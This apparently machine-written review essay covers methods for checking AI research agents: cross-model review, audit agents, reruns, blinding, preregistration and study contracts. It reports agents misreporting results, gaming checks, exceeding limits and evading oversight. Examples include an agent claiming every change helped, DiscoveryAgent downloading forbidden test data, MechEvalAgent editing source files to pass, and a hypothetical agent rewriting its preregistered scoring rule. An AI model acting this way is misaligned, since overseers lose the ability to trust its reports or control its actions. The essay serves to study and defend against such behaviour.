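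| Author | Correct without review (%) | After Claude's review (%) | After GPT-5.5's review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 programs and broke 6 when it reviewed its own drafts, but fixed 3 and broke 13 when it reviewed Claude's. These results suggest that having a reviewer different from the author isn't what matters most. Some of GPT-5.5's improvement on its own drafts may have come from having a second try, since the study didn't compare review with writing another program.

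GPT-5.5's programs improved a lot after Claude reviewed the drafts, but they were no better than the programs Claude wrote without review, and using both models cost almost twice as much per problem ($0.44 compared with $0.23). Someone with access to both models would have done better to have Claude write the programs.

Models also vary greatly in how well they judge their own code. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models updated old code and then judged whether it still behaved the same. They approved 83 of the 262 updates that had changed the code's behaviour (31.7%). Five models approved almost none of their faulty updates, while the other five approved between 20% and 100%. How often a model made these errors didn't predict whether it would catch them. The model with the highest error rate, 65%, approved none of its faulty updates, and another with a rate of 42% approved all of its own.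 These figures don't include false alarms, where a model rejected an update that had preserved the code's behaviour.

### Models that share wrong answers

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

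Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. A strong reviewer from another company may therefore be less independent than one would expect.

This 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the correlation ρ in the formula above. It matters most when a reviewer checks an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing results. If the reviewer also gets half of the author's missed questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will approve 30% of the author's wrong answers.

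Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked mistakes they shared with it as correct. It also underestimated stronger models, since it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

The comparison with random choice probably overstates how much the models have in common. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so unrelated models could still agree on it. If the answer key is wrong, good models that give the correct answer would also be counted as sharing a mistake. The models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from experiments.

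Correlated errors also limit what larger panels can do. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a panel of nine model judges that was worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula for the effective number of votes from *n* judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent judges. An unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

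### A reviewer that reads only the paper

Sakana AI's research system, The AI Scientist, includes an automated reviewer. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes the reviewer's current version, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini. It reads a paper's PDF and writes five independent reviews, which another model call combines into a decision to accept or reject. All five reviews come from the same model, so they probably share many of their errors.

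Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They compared its results with those of an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two human committees judged the same papers. Balanced accuracy here is the average of two rates, a reviewer's agreement with the conference on accepted papers and its agreement on rejected papers.

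| Reviewer | Accepted papers that it accepts (%) | Rejected papers that it accepts (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 83 | 45 | 69 |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 83 | 52 | 66 |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48 | 17 | 66 |

The 2025 papers are the better test because their acceptance decisions couldn't have been in the model's training data. The automated reviewer matches people on balanced accuracy, but it accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, three times the human rate. At a conference that accepted 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, only about 43% of the papers this reviewer accepted would be ones the conference also accepted. That is a serious weakness in a reviewer meant to stop bad research. The comparison with people is only approximate because the human and automated reviewers judged papers from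 different conferences.

The first version of the AI Scientist's reviewer was much stricter in an independent test. *The AI Scientist* (2024) had reported that the reviewer, using GPT-4o, judged 70% of 500 ICLR papers correctly, compared with 73% for people. When *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tried it on ten human-written papers, it rejected nine, including at least four of the five that a conference had accepted. It also rejected all seven papers that the AI Scientist wrote during the evaluation, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize bad papers, because it rejected nearly all the human-written ones too. It read only text, so it couldn't interpret tables or figures.

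Other recent reviewers do somewhat better or about the same. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to reviews. Its reviewer matched ICLR's decisions on 76.2% of 650 papers when it used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and on 67.2% with another model. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that accepted 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted and 52% of those ICLR had rejected.

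Even perfect agreement with a conference's decisions wouldn't show that an AI reviewer can find experimental errors, because those decisions also depend on novelty and importance, and conference reviewers rarely rerun the code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test called BadScientist in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers written to deceive them.

### A judge without the measurement

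A reviewer can see all of an agent's work and still lack the information it needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. A hidden simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps sign-up took, and how long the text was. The agent had no access to the simulator.

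Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. The first accepted the agent's own verdict. In the second, a stronger model judged the change after reading the complete files, the edits and its own earlier decisions. Its instructions required it to demand evidence and warned that decorative additions could reduce sign-ups. The third kept a change only if the simulator's count went up. They ran each method three times, with six changes per run.

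| Who decided | Harmful or useless changes accepted | Real improvements accepted | Best sign-up count reached | Final sign-up count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement after each of the 54 changes, but 56% of them had lowered the number of sign-ups or left it unchanged. In one run, its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise, an email field and a testimonial, and accepted all three even though sign-ups fell to 91.

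The stronger model distinguished good changes from bad ones to some extent. It flagged 60% of the bad changes but also about 37% of the good ones, and 44% of the changes it accepted were not improvements.

The simulator's 0% and 100% follow from its rule, which accepted exactly the changes that raised its own count. The stronger model's performance on a second task is more informative. The goal there was to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, and the model accepted no useless changes. Its trouble on the first task therefore seems to have come from missing information rather than a general inability to judge the work. The agent's own verdicts failed on both tasks.

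One could object that Park and Choi built this result into the simulator, because they chose which features would raise sign-ups and the judge had no way to know which ones they were. They reply that plausible ideas often fail in real website tests too. The size of the gap still depends on the simulator's settings, and the study is only a pilot, with three short runs per method and one agent model.

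An outside measurement can also reward the wrong thing. When the agent removed the step that verified visitors' email addresses, the simulator counted more sign-ups and the change passed. The stronger model had rejected such a change because it would let in unverified sign-ups, and rejecting it was arguably the better decision. Research agents face the same problem when the measuring code is wrong.

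### Opening the run record

A reviewer that can search a research system's saved code, logs and intermediate results has evidence that the report may leave out or misstate. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured the effect of this access using audit agents. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. They then had an auditor running GPT-5.6 Sol look for the altered claims.

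The auditor's F1 was 0.965 with the run record and 0.268 with the report alone. Flagging all 50 claims would have given an F1 of 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims when it had only the report.

Queen and colleagues altered only the report, so the evidence against each false claim was still in the record of the run. Their test therefore measures whether an auditor can find contradictions between the report and that record. An auditor could do well on it and still fail to notice that an experiment was unsound.

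How a system organises its record also affects how well auditors catch errors. Auditors did worse with records from two other research systems. In one, the report had inflated the coverage of some data from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the data summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the other, the report had left out a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed this because the evidence was scattered across several experiments. The researchers were comparing their own system with competitors, and the claims differed between systems, so the exact gaps in auditor performance may not generalise.

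People also found more errors when they had an audit agent. The researchers planted errors in a paper written by DiscoveryAgent and gave eight participants an hour to look for errors. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, and the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The groups were very small, and the first group's better access to the run record could also have contributed to the difference.

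The most convincing case involved an error that nobody had planted. While developing a model that predicts the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data against its instructions. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored an earlier saved state, blocked the source and repeated the later work.

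*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also cites what appears to be a later version of the audit of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. In that version, accuracy was 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with material from the run.

### Rerunning the experiment

A reviewer can also run the code, as the judge in AutoResearchEval did for short calculations. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer called MechEvalAgent that tries to reproduce whole results. They tested it on 30 projects about how language models work internally, 20 by agents and 10 by people. It checked whether the conclusions followed from the results, whether the code ran and gave the same numbers, and whether the findings held in new settings.

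MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist items. Without the ability to run code, or with only the report, agreement fell to about 45%. Random guessing would give 50% on yes-or-no items, so the restricted reviewers were biased as well as less informed. They tended to mark too many items as failed, perhaps because they treated anything they couldn't verify as a fault. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much running the code helps.

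The experts found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the experts missed, mostly in reproducibility and generalisation, which take people a long time to check. Only one expert reviewed each project, and the three experts also co-wrote the study, so it is hard to tell how many of the 51 an independent expert would accept. In one of the 20 failures that only the experts found, a report presented the value from a single translation task as an average over all tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* similarly cites a test in which agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

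In one project, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had evaluated its method on only the first 20 examples. The reviewer, MechEvalAgent, followed the written instructions, used all the examples and got 0.72, which exposed the shortcut. Rerunning the original script with its 20-example limit would probably have given 0.66 again.

A reviewer that can run code can also alter the work it is checking. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a passing verdict, even though it was told not to. It also occasionally changed code it was meant to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. They also had a separate agent check the reproduced results, because the reviewer could misreport its own rerun just as a research agent can misreport an experiment.

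## Scientific safeguards against self-deception, applied to agents

Scientists usually judge their own experiments too, so they faced this problem long before agents existed. Feynman (1974), in *Cargo Cult Science*, told Caltech graduates that they must not fool themselves, and that "you are the easiest person to fool". One of his examples was Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which came out slightly low because Millikan used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Later measurements rose gradually instead of jumping to the right value. According to Feynman, physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a mistake until they found one, while those who got a number close to his didn't look as hard.

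Feynman also warned against following the rules of science in form only. He compared people who do this to South Sea islanders who had seen cargo planes land during the war and wanted them to return. The islanders built runways and a hut where a man sat in wooden headphones, but no planes came. The risk is greater with agents, because an agent can write a convincing analysis plan or self-critique in seconds.

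### Blind analysis

Blind analysis hides the result until researchers have settled their methods, so that they can't adjust the methods towards the answer they expect. In the 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle of about 340° in his apparatus. According to Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (2003), Dunnington had his machinist choose the exact angle and measured it only when he was ready to publish.

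Newer experiments do this with software. The KTeV experiment measured a small quantity that describes a difference between matter and antimatter. Its program displayed

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + *C*,

where the program chose both the sign and the constant *C* at random and kept them secret. The physicists could see that a change in method moved the result, but not in which direction. They revealed the true value a week before announcing it. At another experiment, BABAR, colleagues often reviewed an analysis before anyone saw its result.

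In *Blind analysis* (2015), MacCoun and Perlmutter add that the team should agree, before seeing the results, to publish them whatever they are. It can run more analyses afterwards but should label them "post-blind".

Small choices can add up to a false discovery. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, consider a search that starts with 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. If the physicists tune the rules so that each keeps 1% more events than it should, the apparent signal is

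(1.01¹⁰ − 1) × √(2,500 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 3.1 standard deviations.

An agent that makes ten small decisions about its data while watching the score could produce a similar effect.

There is better evidence that physicists need blinding than that blinding works. Klein and Roodman compared past measurements of four quantities with the average published before each measurement and with the value accepted later. With about 83 degrees of freedom, χ², which measures how far results fall from a value relative to their stated errors, was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the later values. The measurements therefore clustered around what physicists already believed, but Klein and Roodman note that a fault in a shared technique could have had the same effect. MacCoun and Perlmutter treat whether blinding works as an open question, and MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that researchers should test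 it like any other treatment.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that blinding needs at least two parties, a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who works without it. An agent that can open the raw files fills both roles. It could calculate the true score in a separate script and still report that it had worked blind, so the hidden information has to be stored where the agent can't read it.

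In the earlier example of the dropped answers, renaming the two methods A and B wouldn't blind the agent, because the new method's long responses would identify it. Hiding the scores would work better. The agent could still see that one method had 800 scored items and the other 1,000, but it would no longer see the suspicious 13-point jump. Klein and Roodman stress that blinding removes only the experimenter's bias, so it wouldn't fix a faulty scoring script.

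### Preregistration

In preregistration, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report the best one, or to present a pattern found in the data as a prediction. Preregistration has a long history in medicine. Klein and Roodman describe how some researchers repeated a drug trial until it gave the result they wanted, and how medical journal editors then required trials to be registered before they began. A register also lets people find trials that were never published.

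Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much choice researchers have in experiments on language models. She tested for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it, in 2,430 versions of an experiment that differed in the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other details. Depending on the version, models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as proof that the finding was robust.

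Research that Vaccaro cites found that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as expected if preregistration reduces selective reporting. But researchers mostly choose whether to preregister, and careful ones may do so more often, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preregistration.

Vaccaro proposes a template with entries for the exact model version, the full prompts, the statistical test and how malformed or refused responses are treated. The last item would have mattered for the dropped answers, because if the plan had counted every unfinished response as wrong, 59.2% would have been the only score the agent could report as its planned result.

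An agent could satisfy this template by running the experiment first and writing the plan afterwards. It could also write a plan vague enough to fit any result, or register several plans and mention only one. Researchers using the template are supposed to disclose pilot runs, but an agent that leaves reruns out of its paper may leave them out of the template too. A log kept by the computing service would be stronger evidence of what the agent ran.

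### Positive and negative controls

A positive control tests a case where researchers know the effect is present, and a negative control tests one where they know it is absent. These controls guard against a measurement that misses the effect or responds to something else.

Feynman's example is a 1937 experiment in which a man named Young tried to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever he released them. The rats went to the door where the food had been the time before. Young repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor so that the rats couldn't see the lights, but they still found that door by the sound of the floor. They had to learn the task only after he put the corridor on sand. Without those controls, he could have concluded something false about how rats learn. Feynman doesn't measure how many errors controls prevent. The case for them is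 mainly logical, since a measurement that gives the wrong answer on a known case can't be trusted on an unknown one.

A control would expose the dropped answers. The agent takes the baseline's 1,000 responses, 610 of them correct, and cuts off 200 at random before they reach an answer. The score should fall to about 48.8%, because only about 488 correct answers remain. The faulty script, which leaves out responses without an answer, would still report about 61% (488/800). Comparing the baseline with an exact copy of itself would not reveal the fault, because the script would correctly show no difference.

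An agent could technically meet a requirement to run controls by choosing one that can't fail, like the one in AutoResearchEval's chemistry run. It could also try several controls and report only the ones that passed. A developer could make both harder by choosing the controls and not telling the agent which cases are controls.

### Attempts to refute a claim

People who believe a claim tend to look for support and stop when they find it. Trying to refute the claim makes them look for evidence against it.

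In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) describe being misled by their own analysis. They had published a finding that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as König (king), were more likely to become managers. A sceptical psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, asked for the data. Rerunning the original analysis gave the same result, but Simonsohn's better method found no connection. The three then published the correction in a joint commentary. Silberzahn and Uhlmann recommend having another team play devil's advocate, since the people who made a discovery have reasons to defend it.

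MacCoun and Perlmutter, citing a 1984 paper by Lord, Lepper and Preston, call it a proven strategy to consider the opposite of what one expects. That supports looking for counterevidence, but it doesn't show that an agent will look hard when told to. Agents can choose objections that are easy to answer, or name a serious one and publish anyway, as most agents did in AutoResearchEval.

### Independent replication

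Repeating a study with new data guards against lucky results, and having other people repeat it also guards against faults that the original team would repeat. Vaccaro summarises the best-known test, a 2015 project by the Open Science Collaboration. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half as large. Some replications may have failed for other reasons, such as small differences in method, but the gap is hard to explain without a good deal of luck and selection in the original studies.

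Silberzahn and Uhlmann gave 29 teams the same football data and asked them whether referees show more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant link and nine didn't. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card. Because every team used the same data, the differences came from how they chose to analyse it.

An agent could satisfy a replication rule by having five copies of itself rerun the original script, which would produce 74.0% every time. A more independent replication would use new responses, separately written scoring code and preferably a different model. Outsiders often lack what they need to repeat a run exactly. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 research systems released their code, but only 38% released random seeds or execution records.

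### EviBound: no evidence, no completion

Several groups have built or proposed versions of these safeguards for agents. The simplest targets agents that report work they haven't done. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, places one gate before a run and another after it:

1. The agent writes a contract for the task. It names a run identifier, the files the run must produce and the metrics it must record, with their allowed ranges.
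2. At the approval gate, the system rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders. Three agents must also approve the contract, each with a confidence of about 0.7 or more.
3. The code runs and logs its output to MLflow, a program that tracks experiments.
4. At the verification gate, the system asks MLflow whether the run exists, whether it finished and whether every required file is there. It checks the metrics only if the contract requires this.
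5. If a check fails, the system returns the task to the relevant stage, with at most two retries per stage. If those fail too, the task goes to a person.

Chen tested EviBound's gates on eight small tasks, such as training an image model, with one run each. The only model tested was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old. An agent without the gates claimed success on all eight tasks, but MLflow contained no evidence for any of these claims. EviBound verified seven tasks and blocked one whose contract contained a placeholder. The eight tasks took 26 minutes in total with the gates and 24 without them.

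Chen reports that false claims fell from 100% to 0%, but both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The agent without gates did not have to log to MLflow, so some of its claims may have been true but undocumented. EviBound's 0% follows almost automatically from its design, because Chen counted a claim as false if it failed essentially the same checks that the second gate applies.

The evidence that both gates are necessary is also weak. Chen counted two false claims with only the second gate in place, but according to the paper, that gate had blocked both. (One table lists five verified tasks in that condition, and another lists six.) The first gate mostly saved time by keeping tasks with bad contracts from running.

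EviBound would probably accept the dropped answers, because the run finished, the files exist, and the log contains 74.0%. If the contract had allowed only scores between 55% and 70%, the second gate would have stopped that score. But the system sends an out-of-range metric back for "contract refinement", where the agents could widen the range.

### Study contracts

A study contract fixes more than a list of files, and the agent can't change it alone. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, proposed these contracts in October 2026, partly because an agent can complete every task in an unsound study. Their procedure works as follows:

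1. The agent drafts a contract that covers the question, the data, the methods to compare, the metrics, the expected runs, the evidence required and the broadest claim allowed.
2. A person approves it through a channel the agent doesn't control. A confirmation in the chat doesn't count.
3. The system stores a digest of the contract, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text.
4. The system turns the contract into a list of runs and accounts for each one. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the other four stay on the list as failures. Retries don't add to the total.
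5. The system compares each claim with the approved scope and the evidence. A claim that goes further needs new approval, or the agent has to narrow it.

The contract can allow some changes in advance, such as stopping early under a set rule. Any other change needs an amendment, or the work becomes exploratory.

Waks and Glocker argue that reviewing the output more carefully cannot replace the contract. For example, two studies could have identical files, both missing a measurement that only one study's contract required. A reviewer who sees only the files can't tell which study broke its contract.

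Their test fits this argument but is very small. They wrote eight sound study packages and a faulty version of each. A program with access to the contracts caught all eight faults and wrongly blocked none of the sound packages, but it used a rule written specifically for each fault. Eighteen language models reviewed the packages without the contracts and flagged 104 of 144 faulty cases. Each fault that left a contradiction in the package was flagged by at least 16 models, but only two models noticed the missing rule for splitting the data, and only one noticed a missing metric file.

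The models never judged a faulty package to be sound. They abstained in 32 cases, having been told to abstain when they lacked information, and returned no usable answer in eight. Since the program had more information and an easier task, the test doesn't show that the program is a better checker than the models. Waks and Glocker have built parts of the system, but they haven't tested whether agents do better research under it.

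### A plan the agent can still edit

In a hypothetical example, an agent writes a plan before testing its new prompting method and saves it in its working folder. The agent will divide the number of correct answers by all 1,000 questions, count unfinished responses as wrong, and claim an improvement only if the method beats the baseline by at least 4.4 percentage points, about two standard errors.

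The method scores 59.2% and the baseline 61%. The agent then notices that 200 responses hit the length limit. It decides these are technical failures, changes the plan to "accuracy among completed responses" and reports 74.0% as the result of a preregistered analysis. Because the report, plan and code all match, a later reviewer finds no contradiction. The agent may not have meant to deceive anyone; it may have thought it was clarifying an ambiguous rule.

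| | Plan in the agent's folder | Plan locked outside the run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the scoring rule | The new rule replaces the old one | The fingerprint no longer matches |
| The script scores only 800 items | The agent can change the expected number | The list shows 200 missing |
| Planned result | 74.0% | 59.2% |
| Status of the 74.0% | "Preregistered" | Exploratory |
| The plan drops unfinished answers from the start | 74.0% | 74.0% |

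With a locked plan, the agent can still report the 74.0% but has to label it as exploratory. It can also ask a person to approve an amendment, and that person will know that the request came after the results. The most useful response would be a new experiment, with a second plan that sets a higher length limit and uses new questions. This could distinguish between two explanations. The method might help when the model has room to finish, or the 800 completed responses might have been to easier questions.

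The last row shows the lock's limits. If the person approves a bad scoring rule, the lock protects that rule. The lock also fails if the agent has seen results on the same questions before submitting the plan, or if the agent can write the logs that the system compares with the plan. Waks and Glocker assume that those logs come through a path the agent can't alter. Google Research's *Science One Framework* protects scores in a similar way, by keeping the evaluator's raw outputs in a read-only record.

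### Adversarial experiments

A locked plan can hold an agent to a test, but the test may be too easy. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, April 2026) proposes that agents try to refute each claim before anyone publishes it. After producing an analysis, the agent would list other explanations, such as a hidden common cause, biased selection or measurement error. It would then run the checks most likely to overturn the claim and report them with the result. Reviewers would receive a package they can run and have their own agents challenge it. Where possible, someone would carry out a new experiment whose outcome depends on which explanation is correct.

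Fa and Culjak propose this but didn't test it. To show why they think it is needed, they gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. Both succeeded with defensible methods. Per unit of vitamin D, the first found depression scores 0.0045 points lower (95% interval 0.0023 to 0.0068 lower), and the second found them 0.0005 points higher (interval 0.0050 lower to 0.0060 higher).

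Fa and Culjak call these conclusions conflicting, but the second interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had only found an analysis too imprecise to detect the link. An agent told to attack its own claim could instead protect it by choosing checks too imprecise to overturn it.

Fa and Culjak also describe POPPER, a 2025 system that does test hypotheses by trying to falsify them. It runs a series of statistical tests and converts the results into e-values, measures of evidence that can be multiplied across tests. If there is no real effect, the product reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, however many tests are run, as long as every test is included. This stops an agent from testing until something looks significant. Fa and Culjak report that POPPER performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhDs and took far less time. But it works only on existing databases, so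 it can't run the new experiments that they consider most important.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

An agent can also be wrong about where its result came from. It may credit its experiments for an answer that the model could have reached from what it already knew. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, published a procedure for testing this in September 2026. Before the run, the auditors register the task, model, budget, baseline and statistical rules. The result then has to pass up to three gates:

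1. The agent commits to its final output, and the auditors score it on hidden data. It must beat the baseline by a margin set in advance.
2. Fresh agents try to reach the same score. They get the same starting information and any web pages the first agent read, but not its experimental results, and they can't take new measurements. If even one succeeds by any valid method, the claim fails.
3. In an optional test, copies of the agent continue from the same point. Some get true experimental results and others get neutral messages. The true results must lead to clearly better outcomes.

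If none of *n* fresh agents succeeds at the second gate, the upper bound on their true success rate is

1 − α^(1/*n*),

where α is the accepted risk of error. With 96 attempts and α = 0.01, the bound is 4.7%, just under the 5% limit that Ning and colleagues set. A rare route could still escape notice. If fresh agents had a 1% chance of success, 96 attempts would find the route only about 62% of the time.

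Ning and colleagues ran the procedure themselves and issued no formal certificates. Two controlled tasks, tuning a database and choosing settings for a simulated catalyst, passed all three gates. Two tasks with real data passed the first two gates but gave inconclusive results at the third. When agents repeated these two tasks with true feedback, they reached the original score in only 9 of 30 attempts on one and 16 of 30 on the other, so a genuine result may still be hard to reproduce.

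The design of the real-data tasks made the second gate easy to pass. In one task, the agent had to fill in a table of how well 16 versions of a program performed. It started with two values, measured eight and predicted six. The fresh agents had only the two starting values and, unsurprisingly, none matched the original agent's score. The 45 control runs checked only that an agent could copy a marker and submit it, which doesn't show that the fresh agents were good enough to find another route.

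### What the safeguards cost

Locking a scoring rule or counting the expected runs takes almost no computing, but certification takes much more. Ning and colleagues used 504 model sessions ($61) to audit the database result and 419 ($54) to audit the catalyst result. Those tasks were cheap to run, but InnovationEval gave each agent 3,000 GPU hours, so 30 repeats with true feedback and the same budget would take 90,000. It makes sense to reserve such audits for results that other researchers will build on.

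Strict plans can also cause researchers to miss discoveries. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who was looking for a particle decay and concentrated on removing background events, because an earlier experiment had suggested that the decay was extremely rare. Another laboratory then found it at a rate about a hundred times the earlier limit. The signal had been visible in the physicist's data from the first day.

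Klein and Roodman suggest leaving part of the data open for exploration. In the prompting experiment, the agent could explore 200 of the 1,000 questions and keep 800 for the locked test. The standard error of the comparison would rise slightly, from about 2.2 to 2.4 points, but the agent would have a chance to notice early that responses are being cut off.

Empty compliance is harder to prevent, especially if developers reward agents for passing these checks. Waks and Glocker warn that an agent scored on how many of its claims satisfy their contracts could propose narrow studies whose contracts are trivial to satisfy. They suggest testing for this by fixing a worthwhile question in advance, recording every study the agent narrows or abandons, and judging each study's scientific value separately from whether it passed. Nobody has yet run that test. Until someone does, it would be safer not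 to let the agent choose its own question, scoring rule and controls, because it could pass every check without learning anything.
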